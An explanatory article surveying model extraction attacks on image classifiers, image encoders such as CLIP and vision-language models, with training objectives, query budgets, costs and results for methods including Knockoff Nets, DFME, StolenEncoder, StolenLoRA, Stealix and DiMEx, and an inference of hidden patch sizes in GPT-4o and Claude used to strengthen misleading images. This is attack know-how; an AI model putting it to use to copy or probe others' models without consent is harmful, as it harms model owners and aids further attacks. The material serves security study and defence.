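# Model extraction attacks on multimodal models and the role of generated training data

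## What is model extraction, and what changes when the model also handles images?

Model extraction means training a copy of someone else's machine-learning model on its answers to queries. Companies often keep valuable models on their own servers and sell access by the query, so customers send an input and receive an output without seeing the model. This keeps the model's files secret, but its behaviour is harder to protect because every answer can also serve as a training example. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) gathers 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models. The largest group, 47 papers, attacks image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data (here mostly images and text), are a newer target, and much of the reasoning about them rests on results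 from those simpler systems.

Suppose a company runs a paid service that looks at a photograph of a leaf and answers "healthy" or "diseased". A rival collects 10,000 unlabelled leaf photographs, sends them to the service, stores the answers and trains its own model on the pairs. The rival has paid for 10,000 queries instead of paying plant pathologists to label the photographs. The company's model is the *victim* and the rival's model is the *copy*, which papers also call a surrogate, a substitute or a student. The stored pairs of photograph and answer are the *transfer set*. Each answer in it is a *pseudo-label*, a label produced by a model and used in place of a human or true one. The *query budget* is the number of queries the rival may send, limited by either money or the company's rules. A rival without leaf photographs would have to find or generate other images to send.

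The service may return only the word "diseased", which is a *hard label*. Or it may return its probabilities over all answers, say 0.7 for diseased and 0.3 for healthy, which is a *soft label*. The rival then adjusts the copy until its answers come close to the stored ones. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, give the general training objective, which in slightly different notation reads:

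$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(C_{\theta}(x_i),\, V(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the queries, $V(x_i)$ is the victim's answer to $x_i$, and $C_\theta$ is the copy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the copy's answer differs more from the victim's. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy. If the copy gives probability $q$ to "diseased", the cross-entropy against the soft label above is $-(0.7 \ln q + 0.3 \ln(1-q))$, which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. Against the hard label it is $-\ln q$, which keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1. Only a copy trained on soft labels therefore learns that this leaf is a doubtful case.

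The same training has a legitimate use called *distillation*, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, often their own. It becomes extraction when the large model's owner has not agreed. As Oliynyk and colleagues point out, work on distillation commonly assumes full access to the large model and its original training data, and an attacker has neither. An attacker is therefore limited to distillation methods that need only a finished model's outputs.

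### History

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and on BigML, a smaller prediction service. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013 queries, and each copy matched its original on every input they tested. They could copy the logistic regression with algebra, without training a model. A logistic regression returns a confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, so every answer gives a linear equation, $\ln(p/(1-p)) = w \cdot x + \beta$, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for the $d$ weights and the constant. With only class labels and no confidence values, the researchers still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.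 Attackers have mostly copied the much larger networks of later years by training a model on the original's answers instead of solving for its weights.

### Accuracy and fidelity

The true condition of the leaf appears nowhere in the training objective. Where the victim is wrong, the copy learns the error, and this makes "a good copy" ambiguous. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. *Fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Suppose the leaf service is right on 90 of 100 test photographs, and compare three possible copies:

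| Model | Photographs it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10 | 90% | – |
| Copy A | the same 10 as the victim | 90% | 100% |
| Copy B | 10 others | 90% | 80% |
| Copy C | 4 of the victim's 10 | 96% | 94% |

Copies A and B are equally accurate, but B disagrees with the victim on 20 photographs, ten that only the victim gets wrong and ten that only B gets wrong. Copy C is more accurate than the victim but agrees with it less often than A does.

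The right measure of a copy depends on what the attacker wants. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working product, so the copy needs to be accurate but doesn't need to reproduce the victim's mistakes. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy on which to test further attacks, such as images altered so that a model misreads them. Those images are more likely to work on the victim if the copy makes the same mistakes. The strictest goal is *functional equivalence*, where the copy and the victim agree on every possible input, including inputs nobody would normally send.

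When the victim is rarely wrong, accuracy and fidelity can differ only slightly. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With 4,000 queries, their copy reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. The experiment generously assumed that the attacker had all the victim's training images without their labels, and these images contributed much of the copy's accuracy. With only 250 queries, a method that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 87.98% accuracy, against 53.35% for training on the 250 labelled pairs alone.

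High fidelity is hard to reach by training, because training is partly random. The same researchers trained ten copies of a classifier of small clothing pictures on one set of the victim's answers, varying only the random choices made during training. On ordinary test pictures, fidelity stopped at about 93.4%. Fixing every random choice they could control, so that only irregularities in the graphics processor remained, raised it to 93.7%. With nothing fixed, fidelity was 67.1% on images altered to cause errors and 60.2% on random noise. The 93% ceiling is specific to that data set, since the same paper reports 97.61% fidelity for a copy of a house-number classifier. It is safer to generalize that fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it and can be far lower on unusual ones.

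### When the answer is a sentence

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a text prompt and generates a text answer. The leaf service might now accept a photograph with the question "What is wrong with this plant, and how should I treat it?" and return a paragraph. Such a model typically cuts the image into small square patches, and an image encoder turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). A language model then processes those vectors along with the prompt and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

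An attacker can try to steal different things from such a system. The most obvious is its behaviour, which an attacker can steal by training a copy that answers as it does. If a service returns the encoder's vectors, an attacker can copy the encoder by itself. An attacker may also want only hidden settings, such as the patch size. Wang and Luan similarly distinguish stealing functionality from stealing architecture.

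For behaviour, the training objective keeps its form and the loss changes. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, write it down for a victim that describes chest X-rays. For an image $X$, a prompt $T$ and a victim's answer made of the tokens $y_1^*, \dots, y_L^*$, the copy minimises

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p\,(y_l^* \mid y_1^*, \dots, y_{l-1}^*, X, T)$$

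At each position, the copy learns to give a high probability to the token the victim generated next. The attacker in the study sees only the finished text, not the probability of each token, so the answer amounts to a sequence of hard labels, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes.

The leaf classifier had two possible answers, whereas a model that generates text from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible two-token answers, and a paragraph runs to dozens of tokens. A single answer can therefore carry much more information than a class label, but much of the text may be useless to the attacker. Shen and colleagues note that every class prediction from an image classifier helps to train a copy, whereas only some of the tokens in a radiology report have medical content. When they sent non-medical pictures to the X-ray model, it returned simplistic and repetitive reports.

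The queries also change, because each one now combines an image with a prompt. An attacker can ask many questions about one picture and get a different training example each time. This gives the attacker more to cover, since a copy trained on answers to one question may do poorly on another. There is little published evidence on this. Shen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied only the image, although their victim model could also classify diseases and X-ray views. Their experiments therefore tested copying only one of the model's several tasks, and copying a general assistant would require a far wider range of prompts.

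Fidelity also becomes harder to define. For classifiers, it measures whether two models give identical answers. By that definition, two models would disagree if one wrote "no pleural effusion" and the other wrote "the lungs are free of surrounding fluid" about the same X-ray. Researchers instead score overlap of wording or similarity of meaning, and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) proposes measures of attack success specifically for models that generate text.

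Many victim models are built on public models. CheXagent, the X-ray model in the study by Shen and colleagues, contains a clinically adapted version of Mistral-7B, a language model that anyone can download. For one of their copies, the researchers used the same system with the ordinary Mistral-7B weights instead of the clinical ones. Such an attacker starts close to the victim and has to recover only what the later training added. Oliynyk and colleagues regard pre-trained models as a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work had overlooked. Pre-trained models also complicate measurement, since a copy that starts from a capable public model may score well for reasons unrelated to the victim. A fair experiment has to report how the starting model performed before it was trained on the victim's answers.

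### Copying an image encoder

Some companies sell access to an encoder directly. A customer sends an image, receives its vector, called an *embedding*, and can then train small classifiers on these vectors. The best-known encoder of this general kind is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to vectors in one shared space. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers typically use CLIP inside vision-language models as a frozen encoder, meaning they don't train it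 further.

An embedding has no classes, so the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the vector itself. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, start from the average distance between the victim's vector $V(x)$ and the copy's vector $C(x)$ over the attacker's images. With few images this works badly, and they add a second term:

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(V(x_i), C(x_i)\big) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(V(x_i), C(A(x_i))\big)$$

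Here $d$ is the straight-line distance, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and $A(x_i)$ is a randomly altered version of the image, perhaps mirrored or with shifted colours. Such encoders are known to give nearly the same vector to an image and its altered version, so for the second term the attacker can reuse the stored answer for the original instead of making a new query.

In one experiment, researchers copied an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 by using 2,500 images and altered versions of them, querying the victim only for the originals. A traffic-sign classifier was right 79.17% of the time on the copy's vectors, against 80.67% on the victim's. Querying the victim for every altered image as well gave 79.11% and took 252,500 queries. Leaving out the altered images gave 51.50%, worse than the 71.40% that the attacker could get by training an encoder on the same 2,500 images without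 querying the victim at all.

Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder using 113,000 images, less than 0.03% as many as OpenAI had used, and 53.9 hours of training on one graphics processor. Classifiers built on the copy for handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs kept between 93% and 101% of the accuracy of classifiers built on the original. The researchers acknowledge that CLIP is already public and used it as a stand-in for encoders that companies keep private. They also copied a commercial encoder from Clarifai, which sold embeddings at $3.20 per 1,000 queries. The attack used 5,000 queries, which cost $16, and classifiers built on the copy kept at least 95% of the original accuracy.

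Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, object that matching vectors one at a time ignores how the vectors lie relative to each other. Their method, Cont-Steal, borrows the idea behind CLIP's training. The loss falls when the copy's vector for an image points in the same direction as the victim's vector for that image, and rises when it points in the same direction as vectors of other images from either model. In their tests on a CIFAR-10 encoder, queried with a different set of photographs, the copy agreed with the victim on 82.9% of classifications, compared with 76.6% for StolenEncoder and 49.9% for plain vector matching. On CLIP's image encoder, Cont-Steal reached 90.5% and plain matching 55.0%. Cont-Steal's agreement on CLIP fell to 59.8% when the queries were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

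Sha and colleagues also found that a model is easier to copy when it returns embeddings than when it returns labels. When they queried the victim with pictures of house numbers, which have little in common with its training data, a copy trained on embeddings agreed with the victim on 50.7% of test images, compared with 19.2% for a copy trained on hard labels.

These results apply less broadly to multimodal models than the name CLIP suggests. Both teams judged the copies by training new image classifiers on the copied vectors, which does not test whether those vectors still align with CLIP's text encoder, the property that makes CLIP multimodal. The attacks also depend on access to the vectors, which a service that answers in sentences does not return. If a vision-language model contains a frozen public encoder, the attacker can simply download that encoder.

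### Inferring hidden settings

A service that returns only text can still reveal facts about how its model is built. Wang and Luan describe earlier work that reconstructed part of a commercial language model from the log probabilities its interface returned. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred how vision-language models divide images into patches, using only ordinary questions and answers.

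Researchers showed multimodal models a six-by-six grid of coloured squares and asked for the size of the grid, a task people find trivial. A model that divides the image into patches depends on the edges between squares. If each square is exactly one, two or three patches wide, every edge falls on the border between two patches, so each patch contains a single flat colour and the edges almost disappear from the model's input. The researchers varied the width of the squares and found that accuracy dropped at regular intervals. For Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, it dropped at widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which suggests that each patch is 16 pixels wide.

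Some models first resize every image to one fixed size, which blurs the pattern. GPT-4o showed no regular drops until the researchers placed the grid on a larger blank canvas. The drops then came every 14 pixels on a canvas of 448 pixels, every 15 on 480, every 16 on 512 and every 17 on 544. In each case the canvas is 32 times the interval, so the model's internal image must be 32 patches wide. To choose among the possible pixel sizes, the researchers resized images to each one in advance and compared how much the model's answers changed. The answers changed clearly least at 512 pixels, which gives a patch width of 16 pixels.

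| Model | Inferred treatment of image size | Inferred patch size | Public configuration to check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | varies with the input | 16 pixels | yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | varies with the input | 14 pixels | yes |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | varies with the input | 14 pixels | no |
| GPT-4.1-mini | varies with the input | 16 pixels | no |
| GPT-4o | fixed at 512 pixels | 16 pixels | no |

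The values for the Claude and GPT models are inferences, because their makers do not publish these settings. The method for fixed sizes has some outside support, since the same test picked 448 pixels for InternVL 3.5, an open model known to resize images to that size. Individual measurements can be ambiguous. For GPT-4o on the 448-pixel canvas, intervals of 14 and 21 passed the statistical test equally well, but 14 is convincing because the pattern is consistent across four canvases. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

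A full run took about 48,000 queries, though Hu and colleagues estimate that a smaller run costing $10 to $50 is enough to show the effect. A patch size can't answer questions about images, so the result is useful mainly for preparing other attacks. Using the inferred settings, the researchers raised the success rate of deliberately misleading images from 78.5% to 86.5% against GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% against Claude 3.7. They suggest that providers randomly vary the preprocessing, and acknowledge that the inference may fail against systems that crop images based on their content or process them at several scales.

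## Where do the queries come from when the attacker has no suitable data?

The rival in the leaf example already owned 10,000 leaf photographs. An attacker who wants to copy a classifier for a rare disease may have no suitable images, and the scarcity of such images often makes the model valuable. Researchers first tried querying the victim model with public pictures of other things. They then trained image generators from scratch during the attack, and more recently they have used ready-made generators such as Stable Diffusion, a public model that creates images from written descriptions. The victims in all these experiments are image classifiers. The attackers use multimodal models only as tools, so the results are indirect evidence of how hard a vision-language model is to copy.

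### Unrelated public images

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) attacked four classifiers using pictures largely unrelated to the classifiers' tasks. They drew 60,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained a copy of each classifier on the probabilities it returned.

| Victim's task | Victim's categories also found in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's |
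|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 0.96 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 0.89 |
| 200 species of bird | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 0.89 |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 0.82 |

A second public collection, OpenImages, gave shares between 0.81 and 0.93. The bird result is the most surprising, because the attacker's pictures covered almost none of the 200 species. Many of the stored pairs made no sense to a person. The copy of the object classifier had no pictures of Homer Simpson in its transfer set, but it learned to recognise him from unrelated pictures to which the victim had assigned some probability of showing him. A likely explanation is that the victim's probabilities reveal which shapes and colours it associates with each category, even when the picture belongs to none of them.

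The 82% figure for eye disease overstates the copy's success because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. The test set held equal numbers of each grade, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The victim beat guessing by 38.1 percentage points and the copy by 27.7, which is 73% of the victim's margin.

The attacker also had more than random pictures to work with. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) assumes that the victim always returns its full set of probabilities and that the attacker builds the copy on a public network that already recognises images. When the object classifier returned only its top label, the copy kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy that full probabilities gave. Returning the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and the top five to 96%. Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced the copy's accuracy by only about 1%.

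Choosing the pictures carefully helped only modestly. In a second version of the attack, a program adjusted how often it drew from each ImageNet category, favouring those that produced confident and varied answers from the victim and those on which the copy still disagreed with the victim. This raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points on three tasks. On eye disease, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The victim gave confident answers to every picture in that task, so confidence was a poor guide. Careful choice helped more when the attacker's collection contained the victim's training images. For birds, 10,000 chosen queries then did as well as 60,000 random ones. Orekondy and colleagues also tried favouring pictures on which the victim was uncertain, a common tactic when people pay for labels. This worked badly because the victim was mostly uncertain about irrelevant pictures.

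The researchers also copied a commercial service that describes faces, and put the cost of a reasonable copy at about $30. They sent it photographs of faces, because the service returns nothing for a picture without one. The experiment shows that copying a paid service could be cheap, but it did not test whether unrelated pictures would have been enough.

How much the query pictures can differ from the victim's training data depends on the task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used other data sets as queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. CIFAR-100, whose pictures come from the same larger collection, gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. A classifier of house numbers was much easier to copy, and even random noise gave a copy with over 84% accuracy, against 96.2%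 for the victim.

The researchers conclude that similar pictures matter most when the victim's task is complex. They suspect that collecting a good substitute data set for such a task may cost nearly as much as training a model without copying the victim's. Their bad results came from narrow collections, such as images of the ten handwritten digits, while ImageNet covers a thousand subjects. Orekondy and colleagues probably did so well with pictures from outside the victim's field partly because those pictures were varied.

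### Generators trained during the attack

An attacker with no pictures at all can train a network to make them. In the attack by Truong and colleagues, known as DFME, a generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The attacker sends the image to the victim $V$ and also gives it to the copy $C$. Training the copy reduces the disagreement between the two answers, while training the generator increases it:

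$$\min_{C} \max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,L\big(V(G(z)),\, C(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The generator keeps producing images that the copy still gets wrong, and the copy keeps learning from them. The images don't have to look like anything recognizable. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) presents a similar attack, developed at about the same time, and describes its generated queries as outside the victim's normal range of inputs.

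To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if the image changed slightly, a quantity called the gradient. The attacker can calculate the copy's part of this exactly but cannot look inside the victim. Both teams therefore estimate the gradient by nudging the image and asking the victim again. With $f(x)$ for the disagreement on image $x$, the estimate in DFME is

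$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x+\epsilon u_i) - f(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are random directions in which to nudge the image, $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge (0.001 in the experiments) and $d$ is the number of values in the image. If the disagreement rises from 2.000 to 2.003 after a nudge of 0.001, the slope in that direction is 3, so the generator should move its images that way.

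Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image, one for the original and one for each of its $m$ nudged versions. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32$ pixels with three colour values each, so nudging each of its 3,072 values separately would take 3,073 queries. Nudging the generator's weights instead could take even more, as there can be millions of them. Both attacks estimate the gradient for the image alone and then calculate its effect on the generator's weights, which the attacker can do exactly and without further queries.

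Truong and colleagues used a single random direction, which requires two queries per image. One random direction among thousands gives very little information about the true gradient, but the estimate has the right sign because the attacker learns whether the nudge raised or lowered the disagreement. The sign was essential. When the researchers reversed it at random half the time, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

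More directions give a better estimate but leave fewer queries for training the copy. DFME updates the copy five times for each update of the generator, so the share of queries that train the copy falls from five in seven with one direction to five in sixteen with ten. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one or three directions and 20 million with ten.

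These budgets are much larger than those for attacks that use public pictures. DFME used 2 million queries to reach 95.2% accuracy on house numbers, against the victim's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10 it used 20 million queries to reach 88.1%, against the victim's 95.5%, and another 10 million raised this only to 89.9%. Orekondy and colleagues reported prices of $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries for commercial image services. At those prices, 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000, while the 60,000 queries of Knockoff Nets would cost $60 to $120. The DFME budgets also exclude the trial runs needed to find good settings, and the DFME researchers report early signs that the attack is sensitive to those settings.

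DFME works best with the full set of probabilities because it uses them to recover the victim's logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The logits $v_i$ and probabilities $p_i$ are related by $\ln p_i = v_i - c$, where $c$ is the same for every class. In the classifiers that the researchers checked, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so an attacker can recover them by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the mean of the logarithms. DFME then adds up the absolute differences between the victim's logits and the copy's. When it used the logarithms without subtracting the mean, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how two sets of probabilities differ, accuracy was 76.7%. The researchers attribute this lower accuracy to the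 divergence's gradient, which shrinks as the copy approaches the victim and leaves the generator with little to learn from.

Although MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Kariyappa and colleagues report copies with 0.90 to 0.99 of the victim's accuracy on four image classifiers. Truong and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their version of MAZE reached 91.1% on house numbers but only 45.6% on CIFAR-10, less than half the victim's accuracy. Kariyappa and colleagues had declined their request for the original code, but a 2022 version of the *MAZE* paper links to public code. The reported advantage of DFME over MAZE is therefore based on a reconstruction of MAZE by Truong and colleagues, who developed DFME.

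A small amount of real data can considerably reduce the number of queries needed. In an extension of MAZE, the attacker has a small sample of the victim's training images, for example 100, and trains the generator both to imitate them and to produce images on which the victim and the copy disagree. The copies reached 0.97 to 1.0 of the victim's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries than MAZE.

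When the victim returns only its top label, these generators lose most of the signal they need, because changing an input by 0.001 hardly ever changes that label. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) presents an attack for this case. The generator first learns roughly what images look like from unrelated pictures, or even from drawings of overlapping shapes on a plain background, which reduces the number of queries.

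### Pictures drawn from class names

An image generator that someone else has trained on a very large collection of photographs can produce realistic new ones. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt. An attacker who knows that a classifier distinguishes species of bird can prompt it for pictures of those birds.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) builds an attack around this idea. The attack targets public image models that their owners have adapted to a special task with LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For a 768-by-768 weight matrix, which has 589,824 entries, LoRA at the size used here trains two thin matrices with 6,144 entries in total. As with the chest X-ray model CheXagent, the attacker can start from the public base model and only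 has to recover the additions.

The attacker knows the names of the victim's classes. For each name, the language model GPT-4o mini writes varied prompts that specify a subject, a background, a camera angle, the lighting and a style. SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, then draws one picture per prompt. Each picture comes with a free provisional label, namely the class name that went into its prompt. The attack uses these labels to save queries:

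1. Draw ten pictures per class and train a first copy on their provisional labels, without asking the victim anything.
2. Draw a new batch, half as large again as the number of queries planned for this round.
3. Keep a picture with its provisional label if the copy predicts the same class with at least 95% confidence.
4. From the remaining pictures, send the victim those on which the copy is least confident.
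5. Train the copy on both groups, let its own predictions gradually adjust the stored labels, and repeat from step 2 until the queries run out.

The procedure queries the target model only when the copy's prediction has low confidence or contradicts the prompt. It therefore misses wrong provisional labels that the copy also predicts with high confidence.

The researchers gave each attack 10,000 queries and compared the copy's accuracy with the victim's. They tested one copy built on the same public base model as the victim and another built on a different base. For comparison, they ran Knockoff Nets with pictures from a collection of 3 million captioned web images.

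| Victim's task | Web images, same base | StolenLoRA, same base | Web images, different base | StolenLoRA, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes (Indoor67) | 92.59% | 96.60% | 48.87% | 76.09% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 90.71% | 94.53% | 43.76% | 68.82% |
| Dishes (Food101) | 90.62% | 88.47% | 15.89% | 48.90% |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 80.54% | 83.13% | 7.69% | 56.92% |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 77.28% | 88.65% | 14.35% | 61.99% |

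*All figures are the copy's accuracy as a percentage of the victim's.*

The paper's abstract gives 96.60% as the best result "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning the copy and the victim have different base models, but the detailed results contradict this. The 96.60% figure comes from a copy that shared the victim's base, and the best result with a different base was 76.09%.

Much of the copy's accuracy also comes from sharing the victim's base model. With that shared base, ordinary web pictures gave a copy with 92.59% of the victim's accuracy on indoor scenes. Generated pictures added only four points, compared with 27 when the base was different. Copies with a different base were generally less accurate, but this may be partly because the replacement was a weaker starting point. The victim's base had learned from a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, while the replacement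 had learned from the 1,000-category version without using its labels.

On Food101, real pictures from the web did slightly better than generated ones when the base was the same, even though the generated pictures were closer to the victim's training data by Fréchet inception distance, a standard score that is lower for more similar sets of images. Wang and colleagues measured a distance of 19.54 for StolenLoRA's generated pictures and 50.04 for the web pictures.

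Selective querying did not always help either. With the same base, a simpler version that sent the victim generated pictures without selecting them reached 95.01% on flowers and 85.54% on birds, both higher than the selective version's results. With a different base, the selective version did better on all five tasks, and raised accuracy on Caltech256 from 54.78% to 68.82%. The prompts made a clear difference throughout. Without the language model, the simpler version's accuracy on indoor scenes fell from 82.38% to 74.70% with the same base and from 59.18% to 47.09% with a different one.

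After 10,000 queries, DFME's copies reached at most 3.17% of the victim's accuracy. This is unsurprising, since DFME needs millions of queries even for much smaller images. StolenLoRA also worked fairly well with hard labels. Its accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00% with the same base, and the effect varied by task with a different base.

### Prompts that evolve from one photograph

StolenLoRA depends on informative class names, but a service might return "category 3", or a name such as "river" that doesn't show that the classifier expects satellite images. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows no class names and has no skill in writing prompts, but has one real photograph for each class. The victim model returns only its top label.

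Stealix searches for good prompts by using the victim's answers. It combines Stable Diffusion with a public model of the same type as CLIP. For each class, the search starts from a random prompt and adjusts it until its vector lies close to that of the real photograph. Stable Diffusion draws pictures from the prompt, and the victim classifies them. Later prompts have to match the pictures that the victim assigned to the wanted class and avoid resembling those that it assigned elsewhere. For an image $x$ and a prompt $p$, with image encoder $I$ and text encoder $T$, the loss is

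$$L(x,p)=\begin{cases}1-\cos\big(I(x),T(p)\big) & \text{if the victim assigns } x \text{ to the wanted class}\\[2pt] \max\big(0,\cos(I(x),T(p))\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the researchers' example, a prompt for the class "bottle" had also picked up the feature "pool", and this step removed that feature.

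The attacker can't compare the generated pictures with the victim's training data and needs some other way to tell a good prompt from a bad one. Zhuang and colleagues propose a stand-in that they call *prompt consistency*. Stable Diffusion draws $M$ pictures from a prompt, ten in the experiments, and the score is the share that the victim assigns to the wanted class $c$:

$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[V(x_i)=c\big]$$

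If the victim model assigns seven of ten pictures to the target class, the prompt scores 0.7. The attacker later trains the copy on the same pictures and outputs, so no query is wasted.

Stealix then uses an evolutionary search. Each prompt comes from a set of three images: a real one, a generated one that the victim accepted and a generated one that it rejected. Stealix keeps ten such sets per class. It carries the highest-scoring set unchanged into the next round and makes new sets by exchanging images between good ones. Each image in a new set also has a 60% chance of being replaced by a random one from the images collected so far.

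Zhuang and colleagues report a strong correlation between prompt consistency and how far the generated images' feature vectors are from those of the victim's real images. This supports using prompt consistency as a guide when the real data are unavailable. But a high score doesn't guarantee useful images, because the score doesn't measure variety. Ten nearly identical images of one bottle would score 1.0 but teach the copy little about other bottles. The random exchanges are meant to keep the prompts varied.

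The four main tests covered satellite images of land use, photographs labelled by their largest object, ten categories of picture in styles ranging from sketches to photographs, and CIFAR-10. With a small query budget, Stealix improved the copy's accuracy by up to 22.2% over methods that used class names or handwritten prompts. The comparison with Knockoff Nets is less informative because that method's queries came from far narrower collections than the ImageNet photographs in the original attack. They were CIFAR-10 pictures in three of the tests and satellite images in the fourth.

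Ready-made generators are also limited by what they have learned. Zhuang and colleagues present their tests on two medical data sets as an example of the attack working less well when the diffusion model has learned little about the field. This matters because attackers are most likely to lack data in specialised fields. Stealix also needs one real image per class, which is easy to get for household objects but may be hard to get for a rare disease.

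### Searching inside a diffusion model

An attacker can also steer an image generator without using words. Stable Diffusion builds each picture in a compressed form called a *latent*, which in version 1.5 has $4 \times 64 \times 64 = 16{,}384$ values. Any change to the latent produces a different picture. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches this space for pictures that make useful queries.

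DiMEx is designed to avoid the "cold start" of attacks such as DFME, whose untrained generator produces noise and wastes thousands of early queries. DiMEx can generate something like a real image from the first query. Searching the full 16,384-dimensional latent space would take too long, so the attack searches a much smaller space and uses a fixed random matrix to convert each point into a latent. A statistical model predicts which points will score well, the attacker queries the victim there, and the results improve the prediction. The attack also generates slightly altered images around each promising point, so that the copy learns how the victim's outputs change nearby.

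The score is the entropy of the victim's answer, which measures how undecided the victim is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If a victim with two classes gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two classes. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33. Searching for high-entropy pictures should find ones near the border between classes, where the copy has the most to learn.

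In the main experiments, the victim returns only its top label. The table gives fidelity, the copy's agreement with the victim, under that condition.

| Victim's data | Knockoff Nets, 2,000 queries | DFME, 2,000 queries | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | Knockoff Nets, 100,000 queries | DFME, 100,000 queries | DiMEx, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.2% | 35.6% | 52.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
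| CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 25.1% | 41.5% | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 42.1% | 38.2% | 55.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 41.5% | 12.4% | 45.2% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

After 2,000 queries, DiMEx leads on all five data sets. On house numbers, it is 16.5 points ahead of DFME but only 6.9 ahead of the much simpler Knockoff Nets. Its copy still disagrees with the victim on almost half of the house numbers, which limits its usefulness. By 100,000 queries, DiMEx has fallen behind DFME on three data sets and behind Knockoff Nets on two. Its early lead therefore matters mainly to an attacker who can send very few queries.

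The stated method does not fit the hard-label experiments, where the target returns only its top label. This amounts to a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for all others, so the entropy is always zero. Every picture would get the same score, and the scores could not guide the search. Thesia and Suthar do not explain how they handled this. They may have estimated the entropy from the mixture of labels within each cloud of altered pictures, or used the copy's probabilities instead.

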